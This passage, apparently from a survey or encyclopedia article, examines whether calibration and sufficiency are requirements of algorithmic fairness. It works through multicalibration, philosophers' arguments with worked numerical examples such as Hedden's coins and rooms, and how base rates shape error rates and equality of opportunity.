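Halving the tolerance multiplies this number by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. With α and γ both at 0.1, the formula gives 10 million times the logarithm, before any constant factor. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm can work with less data. But Hansen and colleagues report that it overfits easily and is very sensitive to its settings.

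One reason for the large data requirement is that each correction changes which people the algorithm examines next. If it reuses the same data, it may start making corrections based on chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with a technique from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual. The algorithm gets only noisy estimates, and only when its current score is noticeably wrong.

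The number of groups has little effect on the amount of data needed but a large effect on computing time. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by the values of four features. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of this number, which is about 15, but the basic algorithm has to check every group. Faster methods exist for some collections of groups, but in general, finding a miscalibrated group is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

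Multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. A developer can start from any existing model and obtain a multicalibrated score whose expected squared loss is at most 6α higher. Corrections that change the scores a lot make them more accurate.

#### Is multicalibration redundant too?

The best possible score is calibrated in every group that the features can define, so training that came close enough to it would make requiring calibration in all those groups redundant too. Existing theorems don't guarantee calibration for small groups, and in tests on real models, correcting scores by group helped in some cases but not in others.

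How demanding multicalibration is depends on which groups it covers. If the only group is the whole population, giving everyone the average outcome as their score is enough. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) observes that if every individual counts as a group, only the best possible score satisfies multicalibration.

A regulator therefore has to decide which groups count. Hansen and colleagues note that for nearly any imperfect model, someone can find a group in which it is miscalibrated, such as the people whose outcomes it got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a fair test should include only groups that someone could have identified in advance. They imagine a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor might complain that the forecast was too pessimistic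 about the two sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days those would be.

Multicalibration also can't expose information a lender never collected. If the lender in the example had no payment records for anyone, giving every applicant 0.75 would satisfy the requirement for every group its data could define. Preventing this form of redlining would require a separate rule about what information lenders must collect.

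### As a moral standard

Whether people already follow a standard doesn't affect whether it is correct. Most shopkeepers give the right change without being forced to, but shortchanging a customer is still wrong. So the tendency of training to produce sufficiency doesn't show that violating sufficiency is harmless. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan doubt that the requirement would change much, but they still hold that a decision-maker who uses a miscalibrated model needs a moral justification.

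The argument is more damaging to the view that fairness requires only sufficiency. The best possible score always satisfies sufficiency, so anyone who holds this view has to accept that score as fair, whatever its error rates and however the differences in base rates arose. They would also have to accept as fair the lender that ignores payment records in group b.

Corbett-Davies and Goel avoid this difficulty by basing their argument on accuracy. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as the data allow and, in most cases, treating people with similar risks alike. Such scores will typically be calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "largely incidental" and not the reason the approach is appealing. In their view, the lender acts wrongly because it ignores information that would show which applicants are creditworthy.

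## Is sufficiency a matter of fairness or only of accuracy?

Corbett-Davies and Goel treat calibration by group as a by-product of accurate estimates. Several philosophers argue, however, that a score that violates sufficiency can be unfair as well as inaccurate, because the same number then means different things for different people.

### The equal-meaning argument

The argument has three steps:

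1. If a score violates sufficiency, the same number is different evidence about people from different groups.
2. Someone who acts on the number alone therefore treats people differently because of their group.
3. Treating people differently because of their group is unfair, at least without a special justification.

Suppose 50% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and a court detains everyone who scores 0.6 or more. In effect, the court detains women once their risk reaches 50% and men only once it reaches 70%, though it believes it applies one standard. A man with a 60% risk goes free, while a woman with a 50% risk is detained.

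The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known version of this argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He notes that it may support only sufficiency, not full calibration by group. A score that overstates risk to the same degree for men and women is still equally strong evidence about both, so on this view, also requiring scores to match outcome rates is a matter of accuracy, not fairness.

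Most objections concern the second step. The court treats a man and a woman with the same score identically, so whether it treats people "differently" depends on whom we compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike can support either side of the COMPAS dispute, because it does not specify in what respect cases must be alike.

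### People, coins and rooms

Hedden also argues by elimination. He describes a predictor that he considers perfectly fair and rules out any proposed criterion it violates, because a fair predictor cannot violate a condition that fairness requires.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

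In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
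| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the predictor violates ten of them, including equal error rates, equal selection rates and predictive parity. It violates them because the labels in room A are further from 0.5, which makes that room's outcomes easier to predict. The predictor satisfies only calibration by group, which it cannot violate here because each person's score is the true chance of heads.

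The predictor in Hedden's example violates predictive parity. If he is right that it is still fair, then fairness can require at most that scores satisfy sufficiency, not that the decisions based on them do.

Hedden then replaces the coins with real behaviour. Suppose a predictor gives each borrower a score equal to their probability of default, and someone sends the borrowers to two rooms at random. Past injustice may have affected their incomes, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room. It can still violate the same ten criteria.

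This method can rule criteria out, but it cannot show that fairness requires the one that remains, because a fair predictor may have many properties that fairness doesn't demand. To argue that fairness requires calibration, Hedden relies on the equal-meaning argument, and he concludes only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. He also doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, since fairness may restrict what information a predictor can use.

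Sufficiency can conflict with the demand that a predictor ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A predictor then has to use the room to satisfy sufficiency. Hedden would rather allow this than give up calibration. That choice is harder to accept if the groups are races or sexes.

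### Are people like coins?

A statistician can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, or by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that the difference matters morally for predictions about people. They classify Hedden's labels as predictions of the first kind, based on data about one individual. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so tools such as COMPAS predict each defendant's behaviour from what other people did.

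They illustrate the moral difference with a car insurer that has two models. One sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record. The other uses the records of many drivers, including people of the same age and sex, so the driver may pay more because others drove badly. Some philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, which the second model infringes. Other considerations can outweigh this right. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use statistics about other patients if this is likely to save a life.

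Viganò and colleagues conclude that predictions based on other people's data need a justification. Good overall results may not be enough, because the harm from wrong predictions may also have to be proportionate across groups. Equal error rates could ensure this, so fairness might require them for COMPAS even though it doesn't require them for coins.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer questioned whether treating people as individuals differs from using statistics, since judging someone by their own past also relies on generalisation. Viganò and colleagues reply that such a judgement generalises only from that person's behaviour.

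They do not identify a criterion that fairness requires, and claim only that the coin example leaves the matter open. But Hedden's second version makes even this doubtful. In that version, the predictor could be a model trained on other borrowers' records. If using those records wrongs people, it wrongs the borrowers in both rooms. Since the rooms were filled randomly, it is hard to see why different error rates between them would add a further wrong.

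A critic could respond that rooms are not the kind of group that matters. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's features and behaviour. The dispute is then more about how real groups differ from random ones than about whose data the model uses. Either way, the reply defends rival criteria and does not weaken the argument for sufficiency.

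### Does calibration concern only belief?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that whether a score is equally accurate for two groups bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what to do. She considers error rates more relevant to action, but regards a difference between groups in the balance of errors only as a sign of possible unfairness.

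Two of her examples separate belief from action. In one, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. A doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but still recommends treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. In the other, a juror is 75% confident that a man punched someone. At that level of confidence, the juror should vote to acquit in a criminal trial but to hold the man liable in a civil one, because a mistake has different consequences in each.

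Hellman then considers an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Suppose equal numbers of men and women get an A, and 90% of these women know the material but only 60% of these men do. An employer who sees only the grades will think each of these students has a 75% chance of knowing it. A well-prepared man with an A suffers because the employer can't distinguish him from unprepared men with the same grade, but a well-prepared woman with an A suffers in the same way. Hellman concludes that well-prepared students of both sexes have the same complaint. They are asking for a more accurate exam, and she doubts that anyone has a right to the most accurate one available.

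The examples show that a decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but it also depends on the probability. If the evidence made the man's guilt seem 75% likely when it was really 40% likely, the juror would wrongly hold him liable in the civil trial. If evidence misled jurors in this way only about members of one group, those members would lose more cases than they should. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for action.

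Her exam argument compares people with the same grade, but unfairness can also arise between people with different scores. In the court example, women with a risk of 50% lose their liberty while men with a risk of 60% keep theirs. Hiding defendants' sex from the judge would not remove this disparity and would prevent the judge from correcting it.

Some philosophers also think that beliefs themselves can be unfair. Hedden mentions the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a club in 1995 when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. If she assumed this because Franklin was Black, the belief itself seems objectionable, whatever she did next.

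### When does a violation harm anyone?

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating sufficiency is unfair in some settings and not in others. They equate unfairness with discrimination and adopt a definition of it from the philosophical literature. Roughly, an act discriminates if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group, such as a sex or race, and repeating such acts would leave that group worse off. Acts motivated by hostility or contempt can also count.

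In their first case, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they enjoy is worth 1 unit, watching one they dislike costs 1, and not watching is worth 0. A film they will enjoy with probability p therefore has an expected value of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. If films are spread evenly over all values of p, following this rule earns 0.25 units per recommendation on average.

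The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he watches every film with p above 0.3, and his average falls to 0.21. Bob does worse than Ann because the service gives men less reliable information, and Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination.

Equal error rates would not guarantee that men and women do equally well. Suppose the service leads both to watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but p for these films is about 0.1 for men and 0.4 for women. Men then lose an average of 0.8 units on each of these films, and women only 0.2. The example is also an answer to Hellman, since it shows that calibration directly affects how well people can act.

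In the second case, a judge has scores for the risk of reoffending that are calibrated by sex. The judge uses different cutoffs for men and women to equalise the error rates, so the resulting "high-risk" and "low-risk" labels violate sufficiency. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm to defendants is the detention of those who would not have reoffended. Because such men and women are detained at the same rate, Loi and Heitz conclude that neither sex is worse off and that the judge does not discriminate.

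That conclusion depends on how we average the harm. Suppose the judge detains 20% of the people who would not reoffend in each group, and the base rates are 30% and 50%. The harm is equal if we average over only those people, but unequal if we average over all defendants, because wrongful detention affects 14% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The example also concerns labels, while the underlying scores remain calibrated. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what affect the defendants. This is a good reason to judge the labels by their effects, but it doesn't show that miscalibrated scores would be harmless. The case therefore fits Hedden's view that fairness doesn't require predictive parity.

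The two cases show that the effect of a violation depends on who uses the score and for what purpose. A score that overstates one group's chance of repaying may help its members get loans, although some may borrow more than they can repay. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In his view, assessing harm requires examining the organisations and politics around the system.

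### Do we expect sufficiency in hiring?

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people do not demand calibration in ordinary decisions and should not demand it of algorithms. The related chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* develops the argument with an example in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Of these, 180 men but only 20 women are qualified, because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience. A committee has a 90% chance of judging each applicant correctly, whatever their sex.

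| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

The committee's approval is much stronger evidence about a man than about a woman, so its verdicts violate sufficiency. Yet the usual test for bias would find nothing wrong. In an audit study, researchers send employers identical applications under male and female names and compare the responses. This committee would treat them alike. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that at least one of three claims must be false:

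- Violating sufficiency is not unfair in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Violating sufficiency is unfair in sentencing.

He rejects the third. The first is hard to give up, because otherwise men could complain of bias even if the committee favoured them. Suppose it gave men a bonus and approved 95% of qualified men and 20% of unqualified men. Of the approved men, 73% would be qualified, compared with 27% of the approved women. The committee would still be too hard on men by the standard of sufficiency.

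Lippert-Rasmussen defends the second claim by considering several possible differences between hiring and sentencing. If a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange for only one of them to be unfair. It also does not seem to matter whether the employer is the state or a private organisation.

He also adapts an argument that the philosopher Robert Long used against equal false positive rates. Long holds that an inequality gives people a complaint only if it gives them reason to wish they belonged to the other group. An unqualified man in the hiring example has no such reason, because the committee would have been equally likely to approve him by mistake if he had been a woman.

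One reply in defense of sufficiency is that the committee makes yes-or-no decisions, so the example may show only what Hedden accepts, that fairness doesn't require predictive parity. This reply is incomplete, because an employer could treat the verdict as a score with two values.

The second is that sufficiency fails because the committee knows too little about each applicant. If it judged 99% of applicants correctly, 98% of the approved men and 80% of the approved women would be qualified. With perfect judgement, the gap would disappear. The best remedy is therefore better information, which would also help qualified applicants of both sexes.

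Without better information, the committee can't satisfy both the equal-meaning argument, which requires equal numbers to be equal evidence, and the audit standard, which requires identical applications to receive the same number. To state calibrated probabilities for the applicants it considers qualified, it would have to say 84% for a man and 27% for a woman, even if their applications were identical. An audit study would then find sex discrimination.

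Lippert-Rasmussen ends with a compromise, under which violating sufficiency in sentencing is unfair unless the violation reflects different base rates. This would excuse the hiring committee, but not a lender that secretly lowers one group's scores. He also accepts that a violation can be evidence of bias, especially when the groups are equally qualified.

### What does a score mean for someone in many groups?

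Hu (2025), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the first step of the equal-meaning argument. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the outcome may be more common in some of them than in others. To assign a probability to one person, we have to decide which group's outcome rate applies, and there is no agreed method for choosing. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

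In Hu's example, a score of 8 stands for an 80% probability. The table shows how many people with this score have the outcome, assuming the eight subgroups are equally large.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, since the average in every row is 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her probability is 80% if we classify her as white or as 20 years old, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. A judge who knows that the score is calibrated by race still does not know which of these numbers to use. If the judge learned that Emily had a disability, her probability might change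 again.

Requiring calibration in every group would settle the question, but only a perfect predictor could meet it, since any other is miscalibrated among the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that a general method for finding the right group would make calibration unnecessary, because a judge could look up that group's outcome rate.

A defender might make a weaker claim about groups, for example that a score of 8 means the same on average for Black people and white people. Hu considers this "cold comfort" to individuals, who receive their own scores and not their group's average.

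Hedden's concern lies between these two. He asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group. Hu replies that statistics alone cannot show this. If a judge considers only Emily's score, calibration rates do not show whether the judge treats her in a certain way because she is a woman, white or 20.

Hu leaves open whether calibration is connected to fairness in some other way, for example as a sign of problems worth investigating. Others have recently based fairness on something other than what scores mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that a decision-maker must care equally about each group, and that differences between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives are evidence of unequal care.

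### Does multicalibration answer the objection?

Multicalibration seems designed for this problem. If a developer required calibration in all eight subgroups, Emily's score would have to change to 7, and a Black man aged 35 would keep his score of 8. Everyone's score would then match the outcome rate among people of the same race, age and sex.

Hu replies that multicalibration reduces the problem without solving it. An imperfect predictor will still be miscalibrated in some groups, and the right group for a given person may be one of them. Multicalibration may make scores more accurate, but in Hu's view it doesn't ensure that they mean the same thing for everyone.

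Whether this reply succeeds depends on what we expect a score to mean. Multicalibration cannot guarantee that a score expresses a person's one true probability, independent of what anyone knows. But we can settle for a score that has a definite meaning relative to the available information, as the rain forecasts in the earlier example do. Hedden's account allows this, because where outcomes are not a matter of physical chance, he uses the probabilities that a reasonable person familiar with the algorithm would assign.

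On this reading, the group made up of a predictor's mistakes is no objection to sufficiency, because nobody could have identified its members in advance. If a score is calibrated in every group that the available features can define, it means the same thing for everyone, relative to those features. The defender can therefore answer Hu by extending sufficiency to more and more groups, but only the most accurate score that the features allow is calibrated in all of them, so sufficiency then amounts to requiring that score.

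The alternative is to require calibration only for groups that matter socially, such as races and sexes. We can then no longer claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for every individual, but the requirement still rules out one kind of error. Women with a score of 8 have the outcome 67.5% of the time, so at least some of them have scores that are too high, however each of them should be classified. Failing the test therefore shows that some people's scores are wrong, but everyone's score could still be wrong even if the test is passed.

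### Does it matter that training produces sufficiency?

Sufficiency may seem to be a requirement of fairness only because it usually accompanies accuracy. If so, the fact that ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency would support the view that accuracy is what matters. To test this, we need a case where a score has one without the other.

Suppose two models each give a score of 0.6 to equal numbers of men and women. Among the people model 1 scores at 0.6, half of each sex has the outcome. Among those model 2 scores at 0.6, half of the women and 60% of the men do. Model 2 is more accurate for these people, with an average excess squared loss of 0.005 instead of 0.01, because its scores are wrong only for the women. But women can complain that the developer gave men accurate scores and overstated women's risk. Neither sex has this complaint about model 1, which overstates risk equally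 for both. Only model 1 satisfies sufficiency, which compares outcome rates between groups at the same score, while average accuracy does not.

In the same example, a developer could turn model 2 into model 1 by making the men's scores worse, which would achieve sufficiency without helping any woman. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who thinks sufficiency matters can reply that it is one value among several, and that the developer should correct the women's scores instead. Accuracy then determines which way of achieving sufficiency is acceptable.

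Training sometimes fails to produce sufficiency. If more data about a small group would improve both accuracy and sufficiency, the equal-meaning argument for requiring sufficiency is fairly uncontroversial. It is more controversial when a developer can restore sufficiency only by using group membership.

Whether people consider it fair to use group membership depends on the case. Many people think it fair for a court to adopt a separate tool for women after finding that they reoffend less often than men with the same score. It would seem unfair for an employer to mark down women's applications because fewer women are qualified, although the statistical reason is the same. The court's correction protects women from needless detention, while the employer's would further disadvantage women whom discrimination had already kept from gaining experience.

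## Does a calibrated score only pass on differences in base rates?

When a score is calibrated by group, each group's average score equals its base rate, whatever model and features the developer chooses. A better model can distinguish more accurately between high-risk and low-risk people within a group, but it can't change the group averages. Critics therefore object that a calibrated score passes existing inequality on to whoever acts on it.

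Decisions based on a score can also enlarge the difference between groups. In the earlier two-group example, where everyone scores 0.2 or 0.6, the base rates were 30% and 50%, but flagging everyone who scored 0.6 gave flag rates of 25% and 75%. A cutoff of 0.1 would have flagged everyone in both groups, leaving no difference in flag rates.

### How base rates affect error rates

Unequal base rates also lead to unequal errors. The separation gap measures how far groups' average scores differ among people with the same outcome. Liu and colleagues' lower bound on this gap follows from the rule that average scores equal base rates.

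Let x be the average score of everyone without the outcome and y the average score of everyone with it. If these averages were the same in every group, a group with base rate p_a would have an average score of x + p_a(y − x). Calibration requires an average of p_a instead. In the population as a whole, where the base rate is p, the two agree, so p = x + p(y − x). Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the group's average differs from the one separation implies by

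(p_a − p) × (1 − (y − x)).

This net difference cannot exceed the average size of the separate differences among people with and without the outcome. Averaging over groups therefore gives

separation gap ≥ (1 − (y − x)) × E|p_A − p|.

For a calibrated score, y − x is the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains, so the first factor is the unexplained share, or noise. In the two-group example, this gives the minimum of about 0.083 mentioned earlier.

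A trained model is only approximately calibrated, so Liu and colleagues subtract a term that depends on its excess risk:

separation gap ≥ noise × spread of base rates − 2√(excess risk / κ).

Here the noise is what the best possible score leaves unexplained, and κ is 1 for squared loss. In the example, an excess risk of 0.0025 makes the last term 0.1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gap. If the excess risk is 0.0001, the last term is 0.02 and the gap must be at least 0.063.

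Better training thus makes a violation of separation more certain, but not necessarily larger. A model that has learned nothing and gives everyone a score of 0.4 has no separation gap. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate has a gap of about 0.096, compared with 0.083 for the best possible score. Liu and colleagues write that the violation becomes stronger as excess risk falls, but they prove only that its minimum size rises.

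More data cannot remove errors caused by unpredictable events. In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine that most defaults happen because borrowers unexpectedly lose their jobs, and that one group holds less secure jobs. If nobody can predict layoffs when the lender decides whether to make a loan, better data will not equalise the groups' error rates.

If prediction were perfect, the noise would be zero, so the bound on the separation gap would be zero and error rates would not differ between the groups. Average scores would still differ by the whole difference in base rates, with an average of 0.3 for group a and 0.5 for group b. Liu and colleagues' bound for independence contains no noise factor, so removing the noise would not reduce it.

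### Does anyone have a complaint about unequal error rates?

Defenders of calibration answer that the score reflects an existing difference between groups, and that error rates differ because risk is distributed differently in each group. Long (2021), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness.

One of Long's cases concerns students in two sections of a course. In a version with simple numbers, a teacher estimates each student's chance of failing and sends everyone above 50% to a compulsory extra class. Each section has 100 students:

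| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a 10% chance of failing | 80 | 40 |
| Students with a 60% chance of failing | 20 | 60 |
| Students who would pass without the class | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, sent to the class | 8 (10%) | 24 (40%) |

A student in the second section who would have passed can complain that the teacher was wrong, but not that the decision depended on the section, because the teacher would have made the same decision on the same evidence in the first section. If 300 students with a 10% chance of failing joined the second section, its false positive rate would fall to 7%, but the 24 students would still have to attend the class.

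Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. For example, a high error rate might lead an auditor to discover that the teacher collects worse evidence about one section, in which case the unfairness would lie in the evidence.

A defender of equal error rates can accept much of this argument but change the definition of an error, so that a detention is mistaken if the defendant's true risk was below the court's cutoff. Under the usual definition, a detention is mistaken if the defendant would not have reoffended. But a court that detains people for being dangerous makes no mistake when it detains someone with a 90% risk, even if that person would not have reoffended. Under the new definition, fairness requires that people who qualify for release have the same chance of getting it in every group, just as innocent defendants on similar charges should face the same risk of a wrongful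 conviction.

In this version, errors arise only from missing or misleading evidence. It therefore avoids Hedden's coin example, where the predictor knows each coin's bias and so makes no errors in either room.

A calibrated score can still fail the revised test. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 20% or 80%, and the court sees only whether a person has a job. In both groups, the risk is 20% for everyone with a job and for a quarter of those without one. Scores of 0.2 for people with jobs and 0.65 for people without them are therefore calibrated by group. If 20% of group a and 40% of group b have no job, a court that detains everyone who scores above 0.5 detains 6% of the low-risk people in group a and 14% of those in group b.

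Long's reasoning suggests that a low-risk person without a job has no complaint about being detained, because the court would also have detained them if they had been in group a. The defender can reply that this person might have had a job if they had been in group a. If employers discriminate against group b, unemployment is partly a result of belonging to that group, and evidence of this kind tends to count against disadvantaged people even when they qualify for better treatment. The two sides disagree about what to hold fixed when we imagine someone in another group.

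The revised demand is hard to enforce, because nobody can observe a person's true risk. Like the usual version, it also generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. More informative evidence would ease both problems, since a court that knew everyone's true risk would make no mistakes as the revised demand defines them.

*Fair equality of chances* offers a way to choose between separation and sufficiency. It holds that people with an equal claim to a benefit should have the same expectation of receiving it, whatever their group. The theory requires separation when the outcome establishes the claim and the decision is the benefit, as when a borrower who would repay has a claim to a loan. It requires sufficiency when the decision establishes the claim and the outcome is the benefit, as in insurance, if customers who pay the same premium have an equal claim to benefits.

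### Should average scores follow base rates?

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a weaker criterion in 2022, called base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates:

E[R | A = a] − E[R | A = b] = p_a − p_b.

Eva's reason is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must match a difference between the groups themselves. On this view, a fair score must pass on a difference in base rates without exaggerating it. For instance, if white and Black loan applicants default equally often, their average scores should be equal.

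Every score that is calibrated by group satisfies base rate tracking, but the reverse is not true. Hu discusses Eva's example of an insurer that scores drivers only by their credit rating. The example has four kinds of driver, all equally common.

| Driver | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
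| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same base rate, 3.75%, and the same average score, 7.5%, so base rate tracking holds even though the average score is twice as high as it should be. Calibration by age fails because old drivers are safer than young ones at a score of 5% and more dangerous at a score of 10%. Eva considers the tool fair to both age groups because these errors offset each other.

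Hu doubts this. An old driver with good credit gains nothing from the insurer's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. The tool may also be unfair to young drivers, because credit ratings predict accidents only among the old. A young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit, although they are equally safe.

Hu also applies the reference class problem to Eva's argument. We can infer how individual applicants should compare from the base rates of Black and white applicants only if race is the right way to group each of them. The criterion avoids this problem if it concerns only groups, but then it offers individuals little protection, because the averages can match even if a lender ignores every useful fact about the applicants in one group.

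Calibration weakened in this way still conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the two are incompatible except in trivial cases. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof for calibrated scores shows why. It uses only the fact that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates, so it does not need each average to equal its base rate.

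*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduces a different weakening of calibration, called spanning, which can hold together with equal error rates in non-trivial cases.

### Judging decisions by their effects

Other critics accept that a score may accurately reflect base rates, but object to how decision-makers use it. Kasy argues that most fairness criteria build in the decision-maker's interests, because under them a difference in treatment counts as justified whenever it serves the decision-maker's objective.

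- **Promotion.** A company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. It passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, and promotes their white colleagues Emily and Greg. The algorithm had predicted that Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal more likely to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximises profit.
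- **Admissions.** A university predicts applicants' grades and applies different cutoffs to different groups, partly to correct for the historical underrepresentation of minority students. A white applicant, John, complains after being rejected. An auditor finds the algorithm biased, because it did not treat applicants with the same predicted grades equally.

The usual criteria thus approve of a decision that adds to racial inequality and condemn one that reduces it. Kasy proposes to judge decisions by their effects on people's welfare instead, usually giving more weight to people who are worse off. If W₁ is a person's welfare when selected and W₀ when not, the social value of selecting that person is the expected value of

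v(W₁) − v(W₀),

where v rises more slowly as welfare increases. Suppose a promotion adds £10,000 to a salary, and v is the natural logarithm of income. Promoting someone who earns £30,000 is then worth ln(40/30), or 0.29, and promoting someone who earns £60,000 is worth ln(70/60), or 0.15. A company that counted both profit and welfare might promote the lower-paid employee even if the other would contribute somewhat more to profits.

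Equal selection rates are not the goal either. If one group starts out worse off and everyone selected gains the same amount, selecting equal shares of both groups leaves the original gap between them. Equal selection rates also ignore inequality within each group.

Kasy's objection bears on sufficiency in another way, because better prediction can increase inequality even as it brings a firm closer to meeting most fairness criteria. For example, an insurer that knew nothing about its customers would charge them all the same price, but if it could predict every claim, it would charge the sick far more than the healthy.

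The welfare approach has its own difficulties. Someone has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much extra weight to give the worst off. Estimating the effects also requires comparing selected and unselected people with the same features, and a fixed cutoff produces no such pairs.

Kasy's approach changes which outcome to predict and how to act on the prediction, but it still needs predictions that are accurate for every group, so calibration remains useful. To choose whom to promote or admit, the decision-maker must predict how much each person would gain. If those predictions were too low for one group, its members would lose opportunities that would have helped them.

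### Three views of equality of opportunity

Whether passing on a difference in base rates is objectionable depends on who should correct that difference. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three views of equality of opportunity in *Relative notions of fairness*.

| View | What it requires | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now | No one |
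| Middle | Discount differences in qualifications that result from past injustice | The decision-maker, who may pass it on |
| Broad | Give people of equal ability and ambition the same prospects throughout life | Taxpayers |

A calibrated score can be enough only on the narrow view, and only if it is also accurate. On that view, decision-makers should judge people as they are at the time of the decision. If fewer members of one group have the training a job requires, an employer who hires fewer of them does nothing wrong.

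On the middle view, the employer has to ask why the qualifications differ. A university, for example, should judge applicants' grades in light of the opportunities they have had. Texas does something similar by guaranteeing places at state universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class, however well funded the school. A calibrated prediction of grades does not make this adjustment, because it estimates how students will perform given the advantages and disadvantages they have had.

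The middle view becomes implausible if we take it too far. It could require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who can't repay it, on the grounds that they could have in a just society. Barocas and colleagues find the view more persuasive in insurance, where we may want insurers to ignore the cost of an illness that a customer couldn't avoid.

The economist John Roemer traces such disagreements to when the competition for desirable positions is thought to start. Many people think that a college should discount advantages from childhood, but that an employer filling a senior post may judge applicants by what they have done in their careers. The same calibrated score could then be acceptable for the employer to use but not for the college.

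The broad view concerns how society educates and supports people before anyone scores them. If two groups have equal ability and ambition on average, different base rates suggest that their opportunities differed. A calibrated score can reveal such a difference, but correcting it is up to institutions such as schools, which may have to give poor children as good an education as rich children get.

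### When decisions change the base rates

Decisions can change the base rates, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose a court uses the score from the two-group example and detains everyone who scores 0.6. They lose their jobs as a result, which raises their later risk to 0.7. The base rate then rises from 30% to 32.5% in group a and from 50% to 57.5% in group b, so the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points.

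A model trained on the new data could again be perfectly calibrated. Its scores would match the new base rates, and no calibration test would show that the court's decisions had widened the difference between those rates.

The same score can also help narrow the difference in base rates. If the court instead offers everyone at 0.6 a programme that lowers their risk to 0.4, the base rates fall to 25% and 35%, and the difference shrinks to 10 points. The score and the cutoff are the same in both cases, so the effect depends on whether being flagged harms people or helps them.

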